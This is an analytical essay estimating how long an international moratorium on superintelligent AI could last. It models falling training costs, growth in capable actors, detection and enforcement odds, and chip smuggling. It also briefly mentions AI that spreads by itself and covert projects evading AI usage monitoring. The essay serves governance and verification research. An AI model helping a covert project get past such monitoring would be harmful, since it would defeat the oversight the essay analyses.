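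The most important change was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one word at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. In experiments, an LSTM needed 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the size of notable models in 2023 gives an early Transformer an advantage of about 350-fold.

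For models trained with 10^16 FLOP, they suggest that a decade of algorithmic progress might have brought only a 20-fold gain, or roughly 1.3× a year. They conclude that limits on computing power, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Researchers with small computers would get less out of the best ideas and might not recognise them, because an idea that greatly improves large models can look unremarkable in small ones. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* likewise reports that the improvements that help large models most take the most compute to find and check.

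However, that 1.3× does not carry over directly to a hidden cluster of 16 H100s. In a year, such a cluster could perform twenty million times as many operations as the tiny models in that comparison used, and about 15 times as many as Gundlach and colleagues assume for a notable model in 2023. It could therefore use most of the large-scale improvements they describe. A secret project also only needs methods that work at the size it can train, and it could test them at a tenth of that size in about five weeks. Ho adds that the experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, so the results for large models extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude.

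*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers evidence that small computers are often enough for algorithmic research. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power used in the research that introduced each one. About half would have been possible with no more than 8 H100s, half the number the draft agreement would leave unmonitored. A quarter required almost no training, typically because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

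The Transformer is on Barnett's list. Its inventors used one machine with eight of the chips available at the time and about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. 16 H100s could repeat that computation in under two hours. The biggest improvement in Gundlach and colleagues' account therefore took very little compute to invent, although experiments that small could not have shown how valuable it would become.

Barnett's method underestimates the computing power that research needed, because it leaves out failed experiments and many of the later tests that showed an innovation still worked in larger models. The amount needed was also growing, and if the trend continued, the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. But the researchers behind these innovations mostly had plenty of computing power and little reason to use less. Under a strict limit, they would probably run smaller experiments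 and abandon bad ideas sooner.

Economists have approached the question by asking whether AI companies can make up for less computing power with more researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four companies from 2014 to 2024. When they measured computing power in raw operations, extra researchers looked like an easy substitute. When they measured it by how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, extra researchers looked almost useless without more computing power. They had only 27 observations and could not establish which measure was right. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of this debate, also calls the evidence on computing bottlenecks mixed.

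### Better data and automated researchers

A ban on algorithm research could miss much of the progress in training efficiency if that progress comes from better data. Beren Millidge's essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that it does, and a later experiment supports this for small models. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the period, while better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

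Together the gains came to only 1.57× a year. At that rate, the 500-fold gap would take 14 years to close. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a similar figure of 1.6× a year for algorithmic progress when data and model size stay the same. Both rates describe unrestricted research. If 1.6× is the right starting point for a small project, a ban would need to prevent only 44% of progress to slow the rate to 1.3× a year, or 70% to slow it to 1.15×.

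Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP per model and did not test synthetic data, which AI models generate. Much of the improvement they measured came from collecting and filtering web pages. That work would be hard to distinguish from ordinary data processing, so inspectors might struggle to police it. It is also limited by how much text there is to filter. Leading AI companies now spend billions on other sources of data, according to Ho, and a small secret project could not match that.

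Existing AI systems might also do the research. The draft agreement would let people keep using them, and Barnett's 2026 paper warns that restricting human researchers would be far less effective if AI could replace them. The 2026 review judged that the productivity gains from automated research had not yet reached the level needed for AI progress to become self-sustaining, but that newer systems were probably getting close. A halt that began after the gains reached that level would have to control what people did with existing models, which is harder than controlling training.

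Automated researchers still need computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how progress could stall for lack of chips to run the AI researchers, carry out their experiments or train the final model. A project with 16 chips would have to divide them among all three jobs. A government that could secretly use a monitored data centre for research would be much less constrained.

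The evidence is compatible with secret development getting cheaper by anywhere from about 1.1× a year under a very strict ban to 3× or more under a loose one. Keeping the rate near the low end probably requires controls on both chips and research, since half of the innovations Barnett studied would have been possible with only the chip limit in place.

### Sudden jumps

Progress can be uneven from year to year. Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, accounted for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. They describe long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare breakthroughs. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a more recent example. By one estimate that Ho co-wrote, early versions improved results on some benchmarks by roughly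 as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, although they cost more to run.

A tenfold jump is equivalent to about two years of progress at 3× a year, but more than 16 years at 1.15×. The more a research ban slows ordinary progress, the larger the share of the remaining danger that comes from such breakthroughs. In the example that starts at 10^26 FLOP, a single tenfold jump would bring the date at which 16 chips are enough forward from year 44 to year 28. If such a jump had an illustrative 3% chance each year, the chance of at least one would be 46% within twenty years and 70% within forty.

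Better distributed training, which spreads one training run across several sites, could have a similar effect. If ten 16-chip clusters could work together efficiently, they would shrink the gap by a factor of ten without any cluster exceeding the chip limit. Barnett notes that both leading companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on this.

Secret development would get cheaper most abruptly if someone released the weights of a dangerous model, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run it. Anyone who had the weights could avoid the cost of training. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few, and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive. Consumer hardware might soon be enough to run a dangerous model. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*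 (2025), open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less.

Even if the released model were not dangerous itself, a secret project might be able to modify it, or use it to help build something worse, at a much lower cost than starting from scratch.

### Which losses can governments reverse?

Barnett (2026) identifies 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and classifies each by how hard it would be to reverse.

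| How hard to reverse | Ways of losing control |
|---|---|
| Reversible | States refuse inspections; enforcement is too weak; AI companies gain too much influence; cheaters defeat the monitoring of chips |
| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips or new production; distributed training improves; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes |
| Almost impossible | Algorithmic progress continues; new methods make compute limits obsolete; someone develops a dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases AI that can operate and spread by itself |

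The entries in the last row all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because a government cannot reliably prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy. The classification is Barnett's judgement and does not include probabilities. Barnett also thinks there may be no clear warning before a loss becomes permanent, because nobody knows exactly how many chips would have to go missing, or how capable a model would have to be, to make it so.

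For a long halt, this means that lapses in a research ban have lasting effects. Even if governments readmit inspectors after a dispute, researchers will still know any better training methods they found in the meantime. If a ban that had held progress to 1.15× a year collapsed for two years, and progress returned to 3× a year, the compute needed for a dangerous system would fall ninefold, as much as it would have fallen in almost 16 years under the ban.

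Delaying a halt has the same effect. If progress is 3× a year before the halt and would be 1.15× a year during it, each year governments wait takes about eight years off the time the halt could have gained.

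## Does cheaper development mean more actors who would try it?

In the reference case, the covert hazard doubles every ten years. An increase in the number of capable actors could account for all of that growth, even if no actor became more inclined to cheat or better at hiding. How fast this number grows depends on how many actors can afford a project at each price.

### From falling cost to more actors

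Small budgets are more common than large ones. A simple way to describe this is to suppose that the number of actors able to pay a cost c is

N(c) = k × c^(−a)

The constant k scales the number of actors, and a sets how quickly that number rises as the cost falls. If a is 1, the number of actors doubles when the cost halves, and if a is 0.5, it doubles when the cost falls to a quarter. When the cost falls by a factor of f each year, the number of actors doubles every ln(2) / (a × ln(f)) years.

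The table gives the median life of an illustrative halt whose hazard starts at 0.5% a year and rises in proportion to the number of actors. With a = 0.5, if cost falls 1.15× a year, the number of actors doubles about every ten years, which matches the reference case. If cost falls 3× a year, the number doubles every 1.3 years, and the halt's median life drops from 34 years to about eight.

| Yearly fall in cost | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
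|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15× | 46 years | 34 years | 22 years |
| 1.3× | 31 years | 22 years | 14 years |
| 3× | 12 years | 8 years | 5 years |

The formula breaks down if the cost falls far enough. If the cost falls 3× a year and a = 0.5, ten capable actors would become about 2,400 after ten years and 590,000 after twenty. There are fewer than 200 countries, so most of those actors would have to be companies, private groups or individuals.

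Cheaper training also adds fewer actors once other expenses make up most of the total. Suppose a secret project needs $100 million of computing and $10 million for staff and concealment. A tenfold fall in the cost of computing brings the total from $110 million to $20 million, and with a = 0.5 the number of actors rises 2.3-fold. A second tenfold fall brings the total only to $11 million, and the number of actors rises by another 35%. After that, the number can hardly rise unless staff and concealment get cheaper too.

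### What do counts of AI models suggest?

The number of AI models trained above different compute thresholds gives a rough estimate of *a*. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, while Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* listed just over 30 above 10^25 in June 2025. Lowering the threshold a hundredfold raises the count about elevenfold, which implies *a* is about 0.5.

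Other pairs of thresholds give different values of a. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reported about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 but only two above 10^26, which implies an a of about 1.2. It forecast 165 and 81 models, respectively, by the end of 2028, which implies 0.3. The difference makes sense because hardly anyone had reached 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and models of that size would be fairly ordinary by 2028. During a halt, the number of capable actors might likewise grow fastest just after the first few can afford a project.

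Kumar and Manning's data also raise a doubt about the formula itself. They found that models ten times larger used about 8 to 13 times as much computing power in total. Since each was ten times larger, there must have been about as many of them as of the smaller models. Each tenfold fall in cost would then add a similar number of actors instead of multiplying the existing number.

If cheaper development brought in more actors, it would make a big difference to a long moratorium. Suppose there are ten actors at first, with a combined hazard of 0.5% a year, and the cost of development falls 3× a year. If each tenfold fall in cost doubles the number of actors, the moratorium's median life is about 12 years. If each tenfold fall adds ten actors, it is 22 years. The additive pattern is probably too optimistic, because the dataset behind it covers only notable models and leaves out many small ones.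 Of the 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, only 156 counted as notable.

The growth in these counts is less relevant to a halt, because most of it comes from companies spending more on computing, which a halt would forbid. According to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, the number of models above 10^23 FLOP rose from two in 2017 to 127 in 2024. Epoch AI's median forecast for models above 10^26 FLOP rises from about 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030.

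There are also far fewer developers than models. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI assumed that its strictest duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. Computing power is even more concentrated. The United States owned about 75% of the AI supercomputer capacity in Epoch AI's dataset, and China owned 15%. But inspectors would be watching those machines during a halt, so the relevant actors are those who could buy or hide other chips, and nobody has counted them.

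### Many actors with a small chance each

If N actors each have a chance p of causing a breach in a given year, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each actor's annual chance of causing a breach, p, is 0.01%, the chance of at least one breach in a year is about 1% with 100 actors, 9.5% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000. A single actor would take ten thousand years on average to cause a breach, so each could look harmless even if the group made a long halt very unlikely. If a is 0.5, the cost of development must fall 10,000-fold for the number of actors to rise from 100 to 10,000. That would take about eight years if the cost fell by a factor of 3 each year, and 66 years if it fell by a factor of 1.15.

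*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses the same arithmetic to estimate how long civilisations last once biotechnology lets many people destroy them. In its model, E is the number of people, groups or states that could end civilisation, and P is the chance per year that each one does. Civilisation survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(E × y), and its median survival time is about 0.7 / (E × P) years.

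To estimate E, Sotos searched the medical database PubMed for articles on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. The articles listed more than 1.5 million distinct author names, about 180,000 of which appeared on five or more. Sotos suggests that a few new inventions could raise E from two today (the leaders of the United States and Russia) to 10,000. With E at 10,000 and P at one in ten million, the chance of civilisation ending would reach 1% in about ten years. If E were a million, P would have to be below one in a billion to keep the risk that low, which Sotos thinks may be impossible given human nature.

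Both examples have a median survival time of about 700 years, because E × P is one in a thousand in each. Growth in E shortens the median a great deal. For example, if the median is 600 years with constant E, growth of 1% a year reduces it to about 190. Sotos's formula for this adjustment is equivalent to the one that reduces the reference case's median from 139 years to 34.

The weak point is P, because its values are only assumptions. Sotos has some data on E, although publishing five papers on genetic techniques is a long way from being able to build a civilisation-ending weapon. The model also treats every attempt as successful, whereas inspectors would stop some attempts to break a halt.

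### The most optimistic actor decides

Even actors with good intentions could breach a moratorium. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take some irreversible step alone. Each member estimates the value of the step, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is actually harmful, one member who overestimates its value badly enough will cause the harm. A larger group is more likely to include such a member.

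In their model, each estimate is the true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve. When the harm is as large as the typical error (one standard deviation), each member has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the step worthwhile. With four members, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. That chance falls quickly as the harm becomes easier to see.

| Size of the harm, compared with the typical error | 4 actors | 20 actors | 100 actors |
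|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| Twice as large | 9% | 37% | 90% |
| Three times as large | 0.5% | 3% | 13% |

Clearer evidence that superintelligence is dangerous would therefore help protect a halt, because fewer actors would misjudge the danger and adding more actors would weaken the halt less. Experts currently disagree widely about the danger, so the first two rows look closer to the truth than the third.

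The table describes a single decision, so turning it into an annual rate requires an assumption about how often actors reconsider. If they all decided from scratch every year, a halt among 20 actors in the middle row would have a 37% chance of failing each year. But an actor that decided against building a dangerous AI last year will probably decide the same this year, so much of the new risk would come from newly capable actors and changes of leadership. If there were 100 capable actors and their number doubled every ten years, about seven more would become capable each year.

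Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of such a group should act only if their estimates are well above zero. Under their assumptions, the best threshold for a group of four is one standard deviation. In the first row of the table, that would cut the chance that someone acts from 50% to 9%. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues similarly that people who know they are fallible will be more cautious, so the curse does not apply to everyone. This is true, but a halt is most at risk from actors who are sure they are right.

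Acting alone is sometimes good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support holding back. Someone who thinks the halt is a mistake could use this argument to justify breaking it. Even if the argument is wrong, it matters for estimating how long the halt will last, because some capable actor might find it convincing.

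### When actors share reasons to try

Real actors do not decide independently, because a war, a published breakthrough or a rumour that a rival is cheating could tempt many of them at once. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium might set off a chain reaction. Rotblat vowed to tell nobody, and other physicists may have done the same. When war broke out, he decided that Germany might be working on a bomb and told colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. The war gave any other physicist who had thought of the bomb the same reason to speak.

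Shared motives affect how often at least one actor starts a project. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 actors each have an average 1% chance of starting one in a given year. If they act independently, at least one starts a project in 63% of years. Now suppose that each actor's chance is 0.1% in calm years but rises to 9.1% in a crisis, which happens one year in ten. The average chance is still 1%, but at least one actor starts a project in only 19% of years. In a crisis year, about nine actors do.

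If 5% of projects avoid being stopped, the annual chance of a breach is 4.9% when actors are independent and 4.1% when crises bunch their attempts together, which is a small difference. But nine simultaneous projects might overwhelm the inspectors, and the crisis that prompted them might also keep inspectors out. If 20% of projects avoided being stopped in crisis years, the annual chance of a breach would be about 9%. Shared motives are therefore most dangerous when the events that create them also weaken detection.

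Actors can also differ permanently from each other, like the great power and the nine minor actors in the earlier example. Sotos gives an extreme case, in which one capable actor who is certain to act ends civilisation at once, however peaceful the rest are.

### Countries that could build a bomb but have not

Nuclear weapons provide the best evidence on how often states that can build a dangerous technology go on to build it. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, found that 31 countries developed nuclear latency, the capacity to build nuclear bombs, between 1939 and 2012, and only 10 of them acquired arsenals. Japan, for instance, has the technology to make a bomb but has not made one.

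The share of capable countries that did not build nuclear weapons depends on what counts as capable. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, identified 33 countries that had developed technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. According to a review by Lodgaard, 13 of them could produce only laboratory quantities, 10 could produce enough for at least one bomb but did not build one, and 10 built weapons. So half of the countries that could make enough material for a bomb built one. Looser definitions give higher counts. Sagan, in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, quotes a Greenpeace claim that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within months, which is more than the 33 Fuhrmann found in the whole nuclear age.

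The gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium, is a closer parallel to AI because enrichment became much cheaper. An earlier method used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a passage estimating that by 2014, a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year might have cost as little as $20 million. It would have fitted in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator.

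*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a US government contractor's report, which had already concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant for weapons. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

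Kemp explained this restraint in MIT News' *3 Questions*, saying that most countries capable of building nuclear weapons face no serious threat, value their economic and security ties with countries that oppose the spread of these weapons, and accept a norm against acquiring them. The worrying cases are states that are isolated, such as North Korea, have made enemies of the great powers, or are fighting for their survival. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, reports that some countries are considering enriching their own uranium for another reason, to guard against disruptions to the fuel supply.

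Fuhrmann argues that countries may also stop short of building a bomb because the ability to build one can bring influence by itself. When a country acquired enrichment or plutonium technology without racing for a bomb, its votes at the United Nations and those of its rivals became 8 to 12% more alike, whereas they moved 10 to 32% further apart when it did race. This benefit may be smaller under an AI halt. A country could threaten to resume AI development if its ability to do so were out in the open, but it would gain no such influence from a hidden cluster.

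If this restraint carried over to AI, it might help a halt less than the totals suggest. Suppose that 10 in 31 capable actors will try, and that this share stays fixed as the number of actors grows. The hazard is then always about a third of what it would be if every capable actor tried. By the rule for halving the hazard, that adds at most 16 years to the halt's median life if the number of actors doubles every ten years, and about two years if it doubles every 1.3 years. Restraint would help a long halt much more if newly capable actors were less inclined to try than the first ones, so that the number of willing actors stayed about the same. Nuclear history looks more like this, since the gap between the numbers of capable and armed countries has kept growing.

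The nuclear comparison may not carry over to AI, for two reasons. The countries that decided against nuclear weapons did so when other countries already had them and could offer protection or make threats, whereas the first to build superintelligence might expect a decisive lead. The nuclear record also covers only states, and a company or private group that could afford a $500,000 cluster would not risk losing alliances as a state would.

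### Would they have the experts?

An actor needs people who can run the project as well as money to fund it. Kemp thinks finding those people is the hard part of building centrifuges today, and gives Libya and possibly Iraq as examples of states whose institutions held them back.

Montgomery puts more weight on such obstacles in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. The main example is the network of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who stole centrifuge plans in Europe and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete and described a complicated design that its developers had already abandoned. Buyers also lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. Pakistan's design took six years to develop, compared with an average of two for simpler centrifuges that countries designed themselves.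 The shared parts also helped American and British intelligence agencies track the network, and the agencies intercepted a shipment to Libya in 2003.

Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges slowed proliferation overall. This seems too strong as a general lesson, because North Korea learned to make Khan's better design, and Kemp's simpler centrifuges avoid much of the difficulty. But the case shows that a country can obtain a technology and still spend years failing to use it.

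AI expertise might become scarcer during a halt, because people who had trained large models would retire and nobody could legally gain the same experience. But code and model weights, unlike centrifuges, can be copied exactly, and existing AI systems could supply some of the missing skill. If experts remained scarce, the shortage could limit the number of secret projects however cheap computing became, and the hazard would then level off instead of continuing to double.

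### Is fear enough?

A country can build a nuclear weapon and never use it, but many supporters of a halt believe superintelligence could kill everyone, including its builders. An actor who believed this would have little reason to try. If a halt began because the American and Chinese governments were afraid of AI, perhaps neither would want a secret project.

The main objection is that rivals can gain from cheating even if both are afraid. Suppose that when a country goes one step beyond the agreed limit, it gains 5 points and its rival loses 5, but there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 100. On average, the cheater gains 3 points and the rival loses 7. Both would be better off if neither cheated, but each is tempted. If both became more afraid, they would agree on a lower limit, but a small step beyond it could be just as tempting.

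This argument is stronger for small violations than for a breach. If building superintelligence carried a 50% chance of catastrophe, the advantage would have to outweigh that risk to justify the attempt. Governments also sometimes keep their commitments even when cheating would benefit them. However, small violations can add up to a dangerous system, especially if a government does not know where the danger begins.

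A moratorium that relies on fear also needs every capable actor to be afraid. Two frightened governments might restrain themselves for decades, but as development gets cheaper, the moratorium depends increasingly on whichever capable actor is least afraid.

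## How likely is a secret project to be stopped in time?

Once a secret project starts, the moratorium lasts only if someone finds and stops the project before it produces a dangerous system. That depends on how often inspectors or spies find evidence they can act on, and on how long the project needs to produce such a system.

Call the detection rate m, the expected number of actionable findings per year against one running project. The response window, w, is the time between the start of the project and the point at which stopping or answering it no longer helps. If findings come at random at a steady rate, the chance that none comes in time is

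escape probability = exp(−mw)

At an illustrative detection rate of 0.5 a year, the first detection takes two years on average. A secret project that needs four years then has a 14% chance of finishing undetected, and one that needs a year has a 61% chance.

| Years the project needs | Escapes if m = 0.5 | Escapes if m = 0.25 | Escapes if m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 37% | 67% |
| 2 | 37% | 61% | 82% |
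| 1 | 61% | 78% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 88% | 95% |

Only the product of m and w matters, so halving the window raises a project's chance of escape as much as halving the detection rate. A fall in the compute needed for training can reduce both. Suppose a project needs one year to prepare and three years to train its system on the chips it has. If the compute needed falls 1.15× a year, a project that starts ten years later with the same chips can train in nine months, and with m at 0.5 its chance of escaping rises from 14% to 42%. If preparation always takes a year, the chance stays below 61% at that detection rate, however short training becomes. But smaller projects are also harder to find, so m would probably fall too.

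Averages are misleading here, as they were for actors. If half of all projects are careless (m = 0.9) and half are careful (m = 0.1), the average detection rate is still 0.5, but 35% of four-year projects escape detection, nearly all of them careful ones. If every project had m = 0.5, only 14% would escape.

### Detection can only fail once

Worse detection can raise the covert hazard only until every secret project escapes. The hazard could rise about sevenfold if 14% of projects escape today, but only by about two-thirds if 61% do. After that, it can increase only if there are more actors or more frequent attempts.

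In the earlier example, ten capable actors each had a 1% chance of trying in a given year, and 5% of projects escaped, which means that mw was about 3. A fall in mw of less than 7% a year would be enough to raise the escape probability to 80% by year 40. The covert hazard would then rise from 0.5% to 8% with no new actors. The reference case has the same start and end points but follows a different path between them.

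| Year | Share that escapes | Covert hazard | Covert hazard in the reference case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 21% | 2.1% | 1% |
| 20 | 44% | 4.4% | 2% |
| 30 | 65% | 6.5% | 4% |
| 40 | 80% | 8% | 8% |

If detection decays steadily, the moratorium has a 64% chance of lasting twenty years, against 80.5% in the reference case, and an 18% chance of lasting forty, against 34%. Beyond year 40 the comparison reverses, because this hazard can never exceed 10% a year while the reference hazard keeps doubling. If failing inspection is the main problem, the second decade is therefore riskier than a doubling curve suggests.

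### From a finding to a stop

Finding a project does not end it. If enforcement takes d years and fails with probability q, then a project escapes with probability

1 − (1 − q) × (1 − exp(−m(w − d)))

With m at 0.5, a one-year enforcement delay and a 20% enforcement failure rate raise the escape probability of a four-year project from 14% to 38%. A one-year project would escape 82% of the time if enforcement took six months, and would always escape if it took a year. Better detection cannot bring the escape probability below the enforcement failure rate, q, so if a halt depends on stopping 95% of projects, enforcement must fail less than 5% of the time.

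Under the draft agreement described in MIRI's *Summary*, states could impose sanctions, restrict assets and, if other methods were ineffective, carry out narrow cyber or military operations against the facilities. Sanctions are slow, and a strike requires good evidence and leaders willing to order it. North Korea shows that enforcement can fail for decades after a discovery.

A milder recent example comes from US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, new Commerce Department guidance lets companies that bought restricted hardware without a licence keep running it until further notice. During a halt, a project that kept its chips through a similar delay could finish its training run.

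False alarms also slow enforcement. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 suspicious sites, one of which hides a real project. Their test catches 90% of real projects and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites. They should expect about ten false alarms, so any one alarm has only about an 8% chance of being real. If cheaper training forced them to check 100,000 sites to find the same one project, they should expect about 1,000 false alarms, and the chance that any one alarm was real would fall below 0.1%. A government would be unlikely to bomb a site on that basis. It would ask for more evidence, which lengthens d, or set a stricter standard for a finding, which lowers m.

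Someone also has to decide whether a discrepancy is a bookkeeping error or a sign of a secret project. Partly for this reason, Friedman objects to calling Plan A's verification "trustless", arguing that each side still has to trust the original declarations, the inspectors, the standards of evidence and whoever settles disputes.

### How many chips could a state hide?

Plan A's supplement on covert AI projects contains the most detailed public estimates. It gives an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI computing power that China could divert before the deal begins. The estimate assumes that China starts a year ahead and carries out the diversion competently, and that the United States enforces the plan competently. It counts the diversion as successful if the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation, even if American analysts strongly suspect one.

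The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029. The supplement's range therefore covers 200,000 to 2.8 million of them, with a median estimate of 1.5 million, before allowing for any chance that someone finds the hidden chips later. In the branch where China cheats, it has about 500,000. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of chips, using the size of most data centres and the customer records of chip companies. The remaining 1.5% would be three million H100-equivalents, slightly above the top of that range.

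Tracing 98.5% of the chips would still leave 500,000 H100-equivalents untraced, over 30,000 times what MIRI's draft would allow outside monitored sites. If a dangerous system takes 10^26 FLOP, as assumed earlier for illustration, that many chips could train one in less than a week. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the hidden project would instead need more than a decade to win a decisive advantage, because it expects the project to do years of research first, with far less computing power than the leading companies had, while legal AI keeps improving under the deal. Under a complete halt, the project would have no legal rivals to overtake, and a much smaller amount of hidden computing power might be enough to matter.

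Smuggling is a partial test of how well governments can track chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the best ones. For *Covert Compute*, a report for the research nonprofit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data for chips that got through anyway. Kondi found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Kondi also found 50 other shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

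The two searches together found about 500 chips, estimated from the universities' price per chip. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the total, and the gap between the two figures suggests by how much. Intelligence agencies presumably see more than a nonprofit does, but the smuggling continued.

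In *No Red Flags*, a more recent article for the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware ended up in China. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so that is enough power for about a million of them. Plan A's median of 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents therefore looks achievable for a determined country.

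Export controls are a harsh test of chip tracking because no inspectors work inside China and its government has no duty to report what arrives. A deal would change both, but chips that had been diverted before the deal would be missing from the sales records that inspectors would use to trace them.

The smuggling evidence also shows that knowing cheating happens is different from catching a particular cheat. Researchers identified traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). But this kind of detection starts from a finished model, which could already be the breach during a halt.

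### What are a hidden project's chances under Plan A?

The plan's modellers see a roughly 10% chance that a covert project would build AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040 without being detected, according to a comment written on their behalf under Zvi's review of the plan. They argue that such a project would struggle to stay hidden and to use the best legal AIs for its research without triggering their monitoring. It would also have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal.

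It is unclear from the comment whether the 10% includes the chance that nobody tries. If it does, it is a cumulative covert risk over eleven years, equivalent to just under 1% a year, and is close to the reference case's 8% over the same period. If the 10% is instead the chance of success for a project that definitely exists and runs for all eleven years, the escape formula implies a detection rate of at most 0.21 a year, and a lower one if some projects fail because they are too slow. A rate of 0.21 would catch most projects that need a decade, but 81% of one-year projects would escape.

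In *Plan A*, a post on further research, Larsen (2026) says that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the plan, and that substantial uncertainty remains. They are unsure, for example, how much a shortage of computing power slows AI research. Their best guess is that having a tenth of the computing power would make the rapid, self-reinforcing phase of AI progress six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times.

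Extending that relationship to 30 times less computing power gives a slowdown of about 14 times, with a range of 6 to 22. If a leading company could have finished the work in one year and the detection rate is 0.2, the hidden project escapes detection 6% of the time on the best guess, 28% at the fast end of the range and 1% at the slow end. The disputed size of the slowdown therefore changes the escape probability by a factor of more than twenty, even though it doesn't depend on inspectors.

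### Small projects and people who talk

MIRI is optimistic about finding large projects. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that an evader who spreads a training run over several locations is highly unlikely to keep it secret. MIRI's reasoning is that serious training needs a lot of specialised chips, only a few companies can make them, and inspectors can follow chips more easily than they can search the world for hidden data centres. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but add that advances in AI methods could weaken it.

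The case is persuasive for projects with thousands of chips, and much of the technical research on verifying AI agreements deals only with computing on that scale that runs for months. The case becomes much weaker if 16 chips are ever enough. A project that small would break the ban on training without breaking the limit on unmonitored chips, so an inspector counting chips would find no violation, and detection would depend mainly on the people involved.

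The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate how often people give secrets away in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). The arithmetic is the same as for many actors with a small chance each, except that N is now the number of insiders and p is each one's yearly chance of exposing the secret. Grimes estimated p from three American scandals:

- the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, with about 30,000 insiders and six years before Edward Snowden exposed it
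- the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated, with about 6,700 insiders and 25 years
- flawed forensic work at the FBI, with about 500 insiders and six years

PRISM and Tuskegee both imply that about four insiders in a million expose the secret each year. The FBI case implies about 245 in a million.

| Insiders | Chance of a leak each year, at PRISM's rate | Chance of a leak each year, at the FBI's rate |
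|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 22% |
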